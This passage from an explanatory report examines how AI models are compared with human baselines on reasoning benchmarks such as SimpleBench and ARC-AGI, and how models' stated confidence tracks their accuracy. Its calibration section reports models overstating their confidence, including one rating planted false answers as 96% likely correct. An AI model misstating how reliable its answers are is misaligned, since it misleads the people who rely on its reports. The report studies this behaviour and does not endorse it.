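or about 5 percentage points either way. The true average for people like these could then be anywhere from about 79% to 88.5%. Claude Fable 5's 81.9% is inside that range, and so is Claude Fable 5.1's 86.6%. On this evidence neither the old claim that people were ahead of Fable 5 nor a new claim that Fable 5.1 is ahead of people is secure.

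Even this margin is too small, because answers from the same person aren't independent. Some people are better at trick questions than others, and a different group of nine might include more people who are good at them. If people's underlying ability on the test has a standard deviation of 8 points, which seems modest, the margin grows to about 7 points either way.

The leaderboard also lists a best human score of 95.4%, but this is weak evidence that a careful person still beats every model, because luck can greatly affect a score on 25 questions. If all nine participants had the same ability and each could expect to get 83.7% right, the best of them would still score about 94% on average. The 95.4% also doesn't match a whole number of right answers out of 25, since 24 would be 96% and 23 would be 92%. At least one detail of the 25-question account must be wrong, so the margin of error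 is only approximate.

According to Tabbit, the team warned the participants to expect wordplay and traps. The models got a similar hint from the standard prompt, reproduced by Epoch AI, which describes them as always picking "the most realistic answer". Both therefore had a hint that someone who comes across a misleading question in a newspaper would not have.

With those reservations, it is fair to say that the best models had matched an average attentive adult by September 2026. This undercuts the argument that chatbots know a great deal but lack common sense, which was reasonable in 2024, when the gap was 42 points.

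### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI tests go further than SimpleBench and leave out language altogether. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 to measure how well a system picks up something new. As *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes it, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after a transformation, such as filling in every enclosed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

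The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, shows a human score beside the models' scores on its leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-1, the human score is 98%, which comes from one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles and was not chosen at random. Solim LeGris and colleagues recruited 1,729 people online, who averaged 76% on the easier public puzzles and 64% on the harder ones.

The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from March 2025, lists humans at 100%. This means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that any one person solved them all. More than 400 people took part, and nine or ten of them attempted a typical puzzle. A chart in the foundation's technical paper shows that an average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the semi-private set, which is used to score commercial models. The average success rate was therefore 53% if nine people tried each puzzle,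 or 48% if ten did.

The 100% figure shows that some people can solve each puzzle, which is what the designers wanted to know. But neither it nor the 98% is an average person's score, and the 100% isn't the score of a majority vote either. Where only two people in ten solve a puzzle, a vote would usually fail, and nobody could pick out those two without already having the answer. The 100% became misleading when the designers put it in the same column as the models' scores.

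Whether models or people are ahead depends on which human score is used. In April 2026, TAAFT's *AI benchmarks*, a directory's collection of results, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3%. Both models were well below the human score of 100% but far above the average participant's 53%.

Motivation may partly explain why the average participant struggled. The foundation paid $5 for each solved puzzle on top of an attendance fee, and gave people a fixed amount of time instead of a fixed set of puzzles, so they could earn more by skipping any that looked hard. The 53% figure measures how people performed under these rules, and they might have done better with a reason to persist.

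Models had a different advantage, in that they had probably seen similar puzzles before. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that while Gemini 3 Deep Think was solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it referred to the numbers in the grids by the right colour names, although its prompt did not specify which colour each number stood for. The foundation concludes that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It believes that leading models may have practised on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. The people in the room had never seen one. A person who had spent a month on such puzzles would presumably do better too, so the comparison between 85% and 53% partly reflects who had practised.

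### ARC-AGI-3 and its changing human baseline

The newest version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game, which the foundation calls an environment, has several levels that build on one another. Of the 135 environments, the foundation published 25 as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private.

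ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that members of the public came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, for a base payment of around $130 plus $5 for each environment they finished. They had one attempt at each environment and didn't know the study was related to AI. The page reports 458 participants, while the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 across 414 candidate environments, many of which ARC Prize rejected. ARC Prize also excluded the sessions of a small group who clicked through the games with little effort.

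About ten people tried each environment, and an environment qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. This is a low bar, because an environment that only one in ten members of the public can finish would still qualify by chance about 26% of the time with ten testers. The test could therefore include some environments that most people fail, even though its motto is that humans can solve 100% of it.

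The published results for the 25 demonstration environments make it possible to see how far apart the different human figures are. These are totals from the foundation's own list of plays:

| Way of counting | Human result |
|---|---|
| Environments that at least two people finished | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Environments that more than half of the players finished | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Plays that ended with the environment finished | 145 of 342 (42%) |

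All ten players finished the environment labelled r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. A randomly chosen player from this group would more often than not have failed to finish a randomly chosen environment. The foundation made the private environments considerably harder than these for both people and models.

Many players evidently gave up early, so the 58% of attempts that failed can't all be put down to players being unable to work the game out. In the full study, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the 20 minutes after which staff asked people to wrap up. As with ARC-AGI-2, the payment scheme gave players some reason to quit early. Others got most of the way through a game, including four people who stopped one level before the end of bp35.

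The official score measures something else again, which is how many moves a player needs. For each level,

level score = (human baseline ÷ number of actions the model took)²

so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for being faster than people. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a level that the model doesn't finish scores zero.

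The human baseline was originally the second-best player's action count on each level. The foundation changed it to the median player's count after people had submitted nearly a million results on the public games. One reason was that, on at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly that could rule out the shortest solution, so one person's lucky run set the standard for everyone. Suppose five players finish a level in 30, 40, 60, 80 and 100 actions, and a model needs 60. The model scores (40 ÷ 60)², or 44%, under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The foundation said the change made a difference of only about half a percentage point overall at the time.

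The new baseline is the median of the people who finished the level, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck. This makes little difference on the first level, which nearly everyone finishes. In the environment g50t, however, only three of the 14 players finished the last level, so the "median human" there is the middle one of those three. The baseline gets more selective as the levels get harder, and the hard levels carry the most weight.

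### GPT-6 Astra's results

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Six months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private set, depending on the software around it.

This software is called a harness. It passes each new frame of the game to the model, sends the model's move back, and determines what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that ARC Prize used. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The other uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own model, which carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories.

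The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the 99.9% seems the better figure for comparison with people, at least as a measure of what the model can do when its memory works. Human players remember what they were thinking without writing it down, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap that no participant had.

With OpenAI's memory features and the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so the model's lead over a typical participant is larger than these figures. This is the clearest case in this area of a model outperforming ordinary people on something unfamiliar to both. ARC Prize says it had expected the number of moves to keep separating humans from AI.

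The same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, which should still worry anyone who wants to know how reliable "the AI" is. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself on a variant of one game and 97.1% with a harness built by Duke University researchers, but on another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. Someone who reads about a model's score and then opens an app that runs the same model may be using a much weaker or stronger system than the testers used.

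She is also unlikely to spend as much. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private environments. The foundation spent about $13 per attempted game on its human participants, before bonuses.

### Questions that almost anyone can answer

People who hear that models have mastered all this may also have seen one miscount the mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure such failures. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, started from embarrassing mistakes that users had posted on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds: counting objects in a picture, following an arrow, reversing a string of letters, or noticing that a detail in a familiar riddle has changed.

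Four people answered each original question. They could use pen and paper but no calculator, web search or AI, and the typical question took them a minute or two. The paper describes them as raters, not as a sample of the public, so they may be more careful than average. They got 80.3% of the 315 candidate questions right. Kelly and colleagues then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with many that had other flaws. The same raters got 90.8% right on the remaining 136 questions.

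Human accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% largely because of the filter. Removing every question with two or more human mistakes guarantees human accuracy of at least 75%, whoever the raters are. Some of the discarded questions were bad, but a reviewer of the 248 wrong human answers attributed 244 to the person rather than the question. People make mistakes on about one in five questions that the writers had considered easy.

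The writers also selected against the models, keeping a question only if at least one of a panel of models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once. Although both filters favoured people, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models in the November 2026 results, beat the human score by answering correctly 97.8% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4%, and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only 68.7%. The models also answered three reworded or redrawn versions of each question, while the people answered only the original. The models did about as well on these versions as on the originals, so this shouldn't change the comparison much.

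Kelly and colleagues care more about consistency than about these averages. They gave each model several attempts at all four versions of a question and calculated how often it would get 16 out of 16 attempts right, with four attempts per version. The result was 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. A model that is able to answer a question can still sometimes get it wrong.

There is no human figure comparable to these, since each person answered each question once. If people's errors were random and they were right 90.8% of the time, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because a person who has understood a question tends to get closely related ones right as well. Still, it would be unfair to criticize a model's lapses in consistency as if people had none.

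Of these results, the spread between models ought to matter most to a user. The average rater beat Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by 22 points and lost to GPT-6.2 Astra by 7. Even on questions this simple, whether AI is more reliable than the average person depends on the model.

### From answer keys to contested claims

All of these tests have an answer key, and producing one removes the ambiguity and disagreement that make a claim contested. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of questions left after checking that people could solve them. They then discarded another 115 because the wording or picture was ambiguous, the official answer was wrong, or there was a similar defect. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 revised environments when players got stuck on unclear rules, and they banned words, numbers and cultural symbols from the games. Test-makers are right to do this, because a question is a bad test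 question if informed people disagree about its answer. SimpleBench's creator has also publicised errors in MMLU's answer key.

Even so, the scores are relevant to parts of a contested claim. An argument over whether a drug works or a policy cut crime usually contains steps that have a right answer, such as whether the treated and untreated groups were comparable, whether a rise from 2% to 3% is an increase of one percentage point or of 50%, and whether the conclusion follows from the figures. Ordinary people often get such steps wrong, and the best models in late 2026 probably do so less often. Someone who dismisses a chatbot's reading of a study because "it can't really reason" is relying on results from 2024.

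The remaining steps are different. They include deciding which of two studies deserves more weight when they reach opposite conclusions about the same policy, judging whether a source has a motive to mislead, and noticing when the two sides use a central word, such as "poverty" or "violence", to mean different things. SimpleBench's social questions come closest to testing this, but each has six options, one of which is designated as correct. Scores on these tests can't show whether a model consistently favours one side when the evidence is mixed, because the questions contain no mixed evidence.

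The tests also provide little evidence of whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. None of these scores reflects how confident the model or the person was, so a lucky guess on SimpleBench counts as much as a confident correct answer. Experiments on confidence need a different design.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 also give players feedback that public disputes don't, which may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's success. A player who misunderstands a rule can test her idea by making a move, and she knows she got it right when she completes the level. Someone who wrongly concludes that banning phones in schools raises grades gets no such feedback, and neither does a chatbot that agrees with her.

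## How sound the human scores are

A human baseline can support the claim that a model beats the average person only if it is a good estimate of how the average person would do. The participants must resemble the people the claim is about, have a reason to try, and be numerous enough that one or two unusual people don't decide the result. They should answer the same questions as the model, with the same instructions and comparable tools, and the published figure should be their average, with a margin of error. SimpleBench had too few participants, with only nine, and the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2's leaderboard isn't an average.

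*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist based on research about measurement and AI evaluation. It concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the differences between people and models robustly.

Others have proposed minimum standards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, working under the same conditions as the AI. This would be far better than a handful of volunteers, but leaving out adults with less schooling sets the bar somewhat above the average for all adults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how they recruited participants,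 how many took part, what qualifications the participants had and what resources they could use.

### Details that change the result

Most tests would not meet even the reporting standard. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 tests that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Readers can't tell from such poor documentation whether the original studies were careful, though Kang and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove they were careless.

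They then measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these tests. Some participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes around it, and read the question afterwards. These participants got 66.9% right, compared with 50% for guessing. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six beat them in the second, including GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4.1.

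The second condition is more relevant, since people rarely have to judge a picture from a glimpse. But even that condition held people back on V*, a test about small details in large images, because they couldn't zoom in. They got 60.6% right, while the test's own published human score is 98.95%. The comparison is rough, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and reduced each to two options. A model that scored 80% would be far above the first human score and far below the second. The score for people who could zoom in is the better comparison for someone deciding whether to trust a model or her own eyes, since she can zoom in too.

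Older tests of language understanding had similar problems. SuperGLUE, a collection of ten reading and inference tasks, was a standard measure of progress for several years. By 2023 the best specialised systems, such as ST-MoE-32B, had passed the human score on six of the ten. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* The systems had answered every question, but people had usually answered only a sample, which for one task was 3% of the total. For six tasks, the organisers admitted only workers who did at least as well as the median worker in a training round, and then took the majority answer of five of them. The human scores on those tasks were therefore a higher bar than the average person's score.

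### When people disagree with the answer key

Even a large and well-motivated sample can't produce a meaningful score if the answer key is doubtful. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests on subjects such as humour, morality and social situations. Each question had one official answer. Participants responded by moving a slider from 0 to 100, and then rated how confident they were. They agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average:

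| Test | Agreement with the official answer |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| What characters in a story believe and do | 82% |
| Irony | 73% |
| Dark humour | 73% |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 73% |
| Whether an action is morally permissible | 72% |
| Everyday social situations | 68% |
| Ambiguous social stories | 53% |
| Whether a comment is supportive | 45% |

Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring method. On the last test, Ying and colleagues counted slider positions from 34 to 66 as "neutral", so a rating of 65 for a mildly supportive comment was counted as neutral. The figure for ambiguous stories comes from just 120 responses, so it is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Ying and colleagues also chose these tests because they cover subjective topics. People would presumably agree more with the answers to factual questions, such as those in a geography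 quiz.

Other mismatches are harder to dismiss. One item asks whether the comment "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The official answer is "unsupportive", but people rated it on the supportive side, at an average of 69 out of 100. A model can get full marks on this item only by disagreeing with the average rating. Its score on such a test partly measures how well it guesses the answers the test's writer intended, and a model that beats people by 20 points may just be better at guessing them.

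People also disagreed with each other, often confidently. They split over whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic, with ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. An average rating near the middle would match almost nobody's view. Ying and colleagues compare this with The Dress, a photograph in which some people were certain they saw a blue and black dress and others a white and gold one. The real dress did have a colour, so people can split even when a question has a right answer. When they do, "the human answer" could mean the majority's view, the average rating or the whole spread of opinion.

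Comparing a model with the average person instead of the majority answer can make it appear to be ahead. Suppose that on each of ten two-option questions, 60% of people choose the majority answer, and that this answer is officially right on seven. The average person then scores 54% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), while a model that always gives the majority answer scores 70%. The model beats the average person by 16 points while always agreeing with the majority, so its lead gives someone in the minority no new reason to think the majority is right.

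For questions without an agreed standard of correctness, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model resembles a population, but it can't be used to decide which members of that population to believe.

### Why people may score too low or too high

Participants who are bored or badly paid may do worse than they could. Declerck and colleagues report that workers on one SuperGLUE task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 on six others. The best system beat the low-paid workers by nearly 5 points, and Declerck and colleagues suggest that pay could be one reason. That is plausible, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the workers' scores would have risen with better pay.

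Careful people can also lose points because of faulty questions. According to one SuperGLUE passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. Participants must then say whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, so a person who reads the passage properly will be marked wrong. A system trained on thousands of similar questions might still give the official answer by picking up accidental patterns in the data, which a participant who sees a few examples has little chance to learn.

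A newer problem is that some of the "people" may be using AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 respondents online about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. Under 10% of respondents on the recruitment platform Prolific appeared to have used a language model for at least one written answer. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied the human baselines for MMLU and much of SuperGLUE, the share was over 80%. These figures rest on indirect signs, since Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. They detected no use among Prolific respondents who were simply asked not to use it. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which up to 24% of workers ignored such a request.

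If participants use AI, the human score will usually be too high. Suppose people alone would get 60% right and a model gets 90%. If a fifth of the participants paste in the model's answers, the human score rises to 66%. If four fifths do, it rises to 84%, and the model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 6. Nobody has shown that this happened on a particular reasoning test. The MMLU baseline predates ChatGPT, and staff supervised the ARC-AGI-3 participants. But an online baseline collected since 2023 needs some evidence that participants answered without AI.

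### Why models may score too low

In 2024 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported that people understood short English statements better than every model tested, including GPT-4. A typical item describes who kissed whom among several people, then asks whether Mary was kissed. In the text, Mary kisses other people but nobody is described as kissing her, so the official answer is "no", even though someone who kisses her friends has probably been kissed back. Two fifths of the items involved actions like this, which people usually do to each other.

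Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the same items to 120 people. Half saw the statement and question together, as in the original study, and got 85.2% right. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared, so they couldn't reread it, and got 73.0% right. An earlier version of the paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), reports scores of 76% for Falcon-180B and 81% for GPT-4. Both models' scores fall between those of the two human groups.

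Rakshit and colleagues think the condition without rereading tests comprehension better, because listeners can't replay what they have just heard. This may be right for studying language, but it is less convincing for testing reliability, because the models had the whole text available when they answered, and a person who needs to get something right will read it twice. The choice makes no difference for two newer models, OpenAI's o1-mini (2024) and GPT-5 (2025), which got every item right when Rakshit and colleagues tested them in December 2025.

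The original human score was 90%, about 5 points above the new figure for people who could reread. Rakshit and colleagues note that Dentella's team had counted some very easy check questions, such as whether a door is red after the text has said so. But these made up only 5% of the total, so they could account for less than 1 point of the gap. The rest may come from differences between the two groups of participants.

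The models had also lost points because of how their answers were marked. Dentella's team had asked them for one-word answers and longer ones, and had marked the longer ones by hand. One model replied that the text didn't say whether Molly had hugged John, which seems the best possible answer, but the official answer was "no", so the markers counted the reply as an error. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 new participants to judge 840 of the longer answers and changed a mark only if at least 80% of an answer's judges disagreed with it. Under that rule, 191 answers changed from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain for the models of about 16 percentage points. The judges fell short of 80% agreement on nearly two fifths of the answers, so whether a model had made a mistake was often open to dispute.

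### Performance and competence

Rakshit and colleagues also showed how a test can hide what a system knows. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, assigned a higher probability to the official answer than to the alternative on every item, although its written answers had contained mistakes.

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies handle toys too clumsily to show any knowledge of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface,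 which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

Firestone, who was writing about systems that label images, suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- Give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a machine label it a dog, while people notice nothing. When researchers made the machines view images through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them looked dog-like to people too.
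- Give people machine limits. Some systems label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that they must choose from a fixed list. People who have to choose from the same kind of list tend to agree with the machine.
- Adapt the task to each side when identical conditions would be unfair, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money.

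Fairer tests don't always remove the difference between people and machines. Nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when tested on whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone accepts this as a real gap. His examples predate chatbots, so they are still useful for illustrating the method, but not for judging what machines can do now.

The distinction between competence and performance matters less to someone who needs an answer than to a scientist. If a chatbot gives her the wrong answer, it doesn't help her that the right one had a higher probability inside the model. She needs to know how well the model performs when people like her use it, compared with how well she performs with her usual time and tools. The model's competence becomes relevant if she can bring it out, for example by rewording a question or attaching the document it's about.

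In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws six principles for testing unfamiliar minds from research on babies and animals. She says researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other creatures, run control experiments to rule out other explanations, vary the test questions, be curious about how a system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study failures as closely as successes.

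Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Hans had been reading people's faces, which unintentionally showed him when to stop tapping.

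Mitchell and her colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in AI models of 2025. They gave OpenAI's o3 and two other models simple puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI and asked for the rule as well as the solution. When the models solved a puzzle correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In other cases they had relied on accidental features, such as the numbers that stood for colours. A right answer reached this way still counts towards accuracy, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will solve the next puzzle, where the accidental feature may be missing. The result needs repeating with the much stronger models of late 2026.

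Mitchell's principles apply to human baselines too. Researchers could run a control experiment to check whether online participants are pasting in a chatbot's answers, and could study participants' failures to see whether they misunderstood the instructions, gave up early or could not do the task.

### Testing people and AI together

Another response is to measure mainly how much better people do with an AI's help. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose this in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, arguing that tests which reward AI for beating people push developers to build replacements for them. They would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first check, use simulated users for quick experiments, and save trials with real people mainly for systems that are close to release.

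In their proposed first trial, participants would fix real software problems alone, with an AI in real time, or by handing work back and forth with it. The AI would also work alone. The researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved and how quickly, how often people accepted or overruled the AI's suggestions, and whether they were right to. They would also test participants without help before and after the trial to see whether they had learned anything.

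Trials with people are slow and expensive, and their results vary with the participants, especially with how skilled they are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share facilities and use established methods from psychology and medicine. They admit that simulated users probably show less bias, tiredness and variety than real ones, so simulations can't replace trials with people.

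The record of accepted and overruled suggestions would be the most valuable part for someone deciding whom to believe. In the earlier example, a user gets 70 of 100 questions right alone and an AI gets 85. If people like her get 92 right with the AI's help, they are overruling it in mostly the right places, and she has good reason to act on her own doubts. If they get 78, they would do better to accept every answer. She couldn't tell which is true from the solo scores. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier research in which people got worse results after the AI they worked with was made more accurate, because they found it harder to predict when it would be wrong.

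A team trial would still produce an average, so a user who is better or worse than most at spotting errors couldn't tell from it how well she would do, unless the researchers reported results for different kinds of participant. The trial also wouldn't compare the AI with other sources, such as a search engine, unless the researchers added those as conditions.

Kulveit and colleagues want to begin with program repair because it is relatively easy to check whether a repaired program works. For contested claims with no agreed answer, researchers couldn't count how often a person was right to overrule the AI. They could still ask people how satisfied they felt, how much they learned and how smoothly the work went, but someone who leaves a pleasant conversation more convinced of a mistake might rate all three highly.

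## Experiments that compare the confidence of models and people

The tests in the last two sections can't show whether a model sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Psychologists have compared people's confidence with their accuracy since at least the 1970s, and several teams have applied the same methods to language models.

### How researchers measure confidence

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

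overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

A negative result means underconfidence. The weakness of this measure is that errors in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers therefore also sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example putting everything between 80% and 90% in one bin, and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

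ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose that Maria answers 100 quiz questions and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

Her average confidence is 78% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60) and her accuracy is 75%, so she is overconfident by only 3 points. But her ECE is 15 points (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 15), because she is too sure of most of her answers and not sure enough of the others.

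Maria's confidence also fails to discriminate between right and wrong answers, since she is right equally often at both levels. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect discrimination scores 1, and Maria scores 0.5, the same as someone who picks confidence levels at random. If she said "75%" every time, her ECE would fall to zero, but her AUROC would still be 0.5.

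ECE also changes with the number and width of the bins, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Noise alone can produce this effect, so it doesn't necessarily show vanity or timidity.

Suppose half of Tom's quizzes are easy, and he gets 90% right on those, while half are hard, and he gets 50% right. He misjudges which kind he is taking on one quiz in four. Three quarters of the quizzes that feel easy are easy, so he gets 80% right on that group (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50). On those that feel hard, he gets 60% right. If he knows this and predicts these scores, his calibration is perfect.

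If a researcher sorts the quizzes by their real difficulty, Tom appears underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones. On the easy quizzes, he says 80% three quarters of the time and 60% otherwise, so his average confidence is 75%, which is 15 points below his accuracy. On the hard quizzes, his average confidence is 65%, which is 15 points above his accuracy. He shows a large hard–easy effect even though he is using the information he has as well as anyone could.

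A hard–easy effect is therefore not in itself a sign of poor judgment. It does complicate comparisons, because average overconfidence depends on how hard a test is for the person or model taking it. If a quiz is easy for a model and hard for people, the model will look less overconfident even if both are equally good at judging their own accuracy. The effect also matters for contested claims, because many of them are hard questions, on which both people and models are likely to be overconfident.

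### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in 11 models, the newest of them from 2025. They preregistered the study, which means that they committed in advance to a set of analyses. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. (The paper's results for its six separate question sets imply lower levels, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the same gap.)

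The average hides large differences between kinds of question. These figures are averages over the 11 models:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 points |
| Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 points |
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 points |
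| Guessing a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 points |
| Judging answers, about half of them false | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 points |

A test made up only of the first two sets would have shown that models are too modest.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same 86 logic puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%, while its o3 got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%. Anyone who chose between them by stated confidence alone would have trusted the less accurate model.

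In the last set, Michael and colleagues gave each model an answer it had not produced, described it as the model's own, and asked for the probability that it was correct. About half of the answers were deliberate fabrications, and 52% were correct. The average estimate was 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for o3. This tests whether a model can detect a planted mistake, which is useful but not quite the same as recognizing that its own work may be wrong.

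The guesses about age at death come from LifeEval, a test that Michael and colleagues designed to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. In a typical question, the test-taker guesses the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, then estimates the chance that the guess is within five years of the truth. US government life tables give the true probability for any guess. The margin ranges from one year to 20 years, and a wider margin makes the question easier. Even the best possible guesses would fall within the margin only 56.8% of the time on average.

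With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. Tom couldn't always tell how hard a quiz was, which helps explain this pattern in his case. LifeEval's questions state the margin, so misjudged difficulty is a much weaker explanation for the models' errors.

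Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did far better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. The five reasoning models gave an average confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%, with an average ECE of 3.7 points. The six chat models gave an average confidence of 66.5% and scored 52.8%, with an ECE of 15 points. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 did worst, with confidence that averaged about 80% and hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

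Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check answers for signs of this, and found strong evidence in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they found it in fewer than 1% of answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which still had ECEs of only 4 and 6 points. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage of reasoning models.

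Only models took these tests. Michael and colleagues conclude that models, like people, are overconfident, but the part about people comes from earlier research that used other questions. Their results describe the models' confidence but can't show whether an average person would have done better or worse.

### Does confidence follow difficulty?

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, did set models' results beside human data. They tested three models from 2024, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The human data came from people who took quizzes in a psychology experiment that Don Moore and Paul Healy published in 2008. (Moore is also a co-author of the study with 11 models.)

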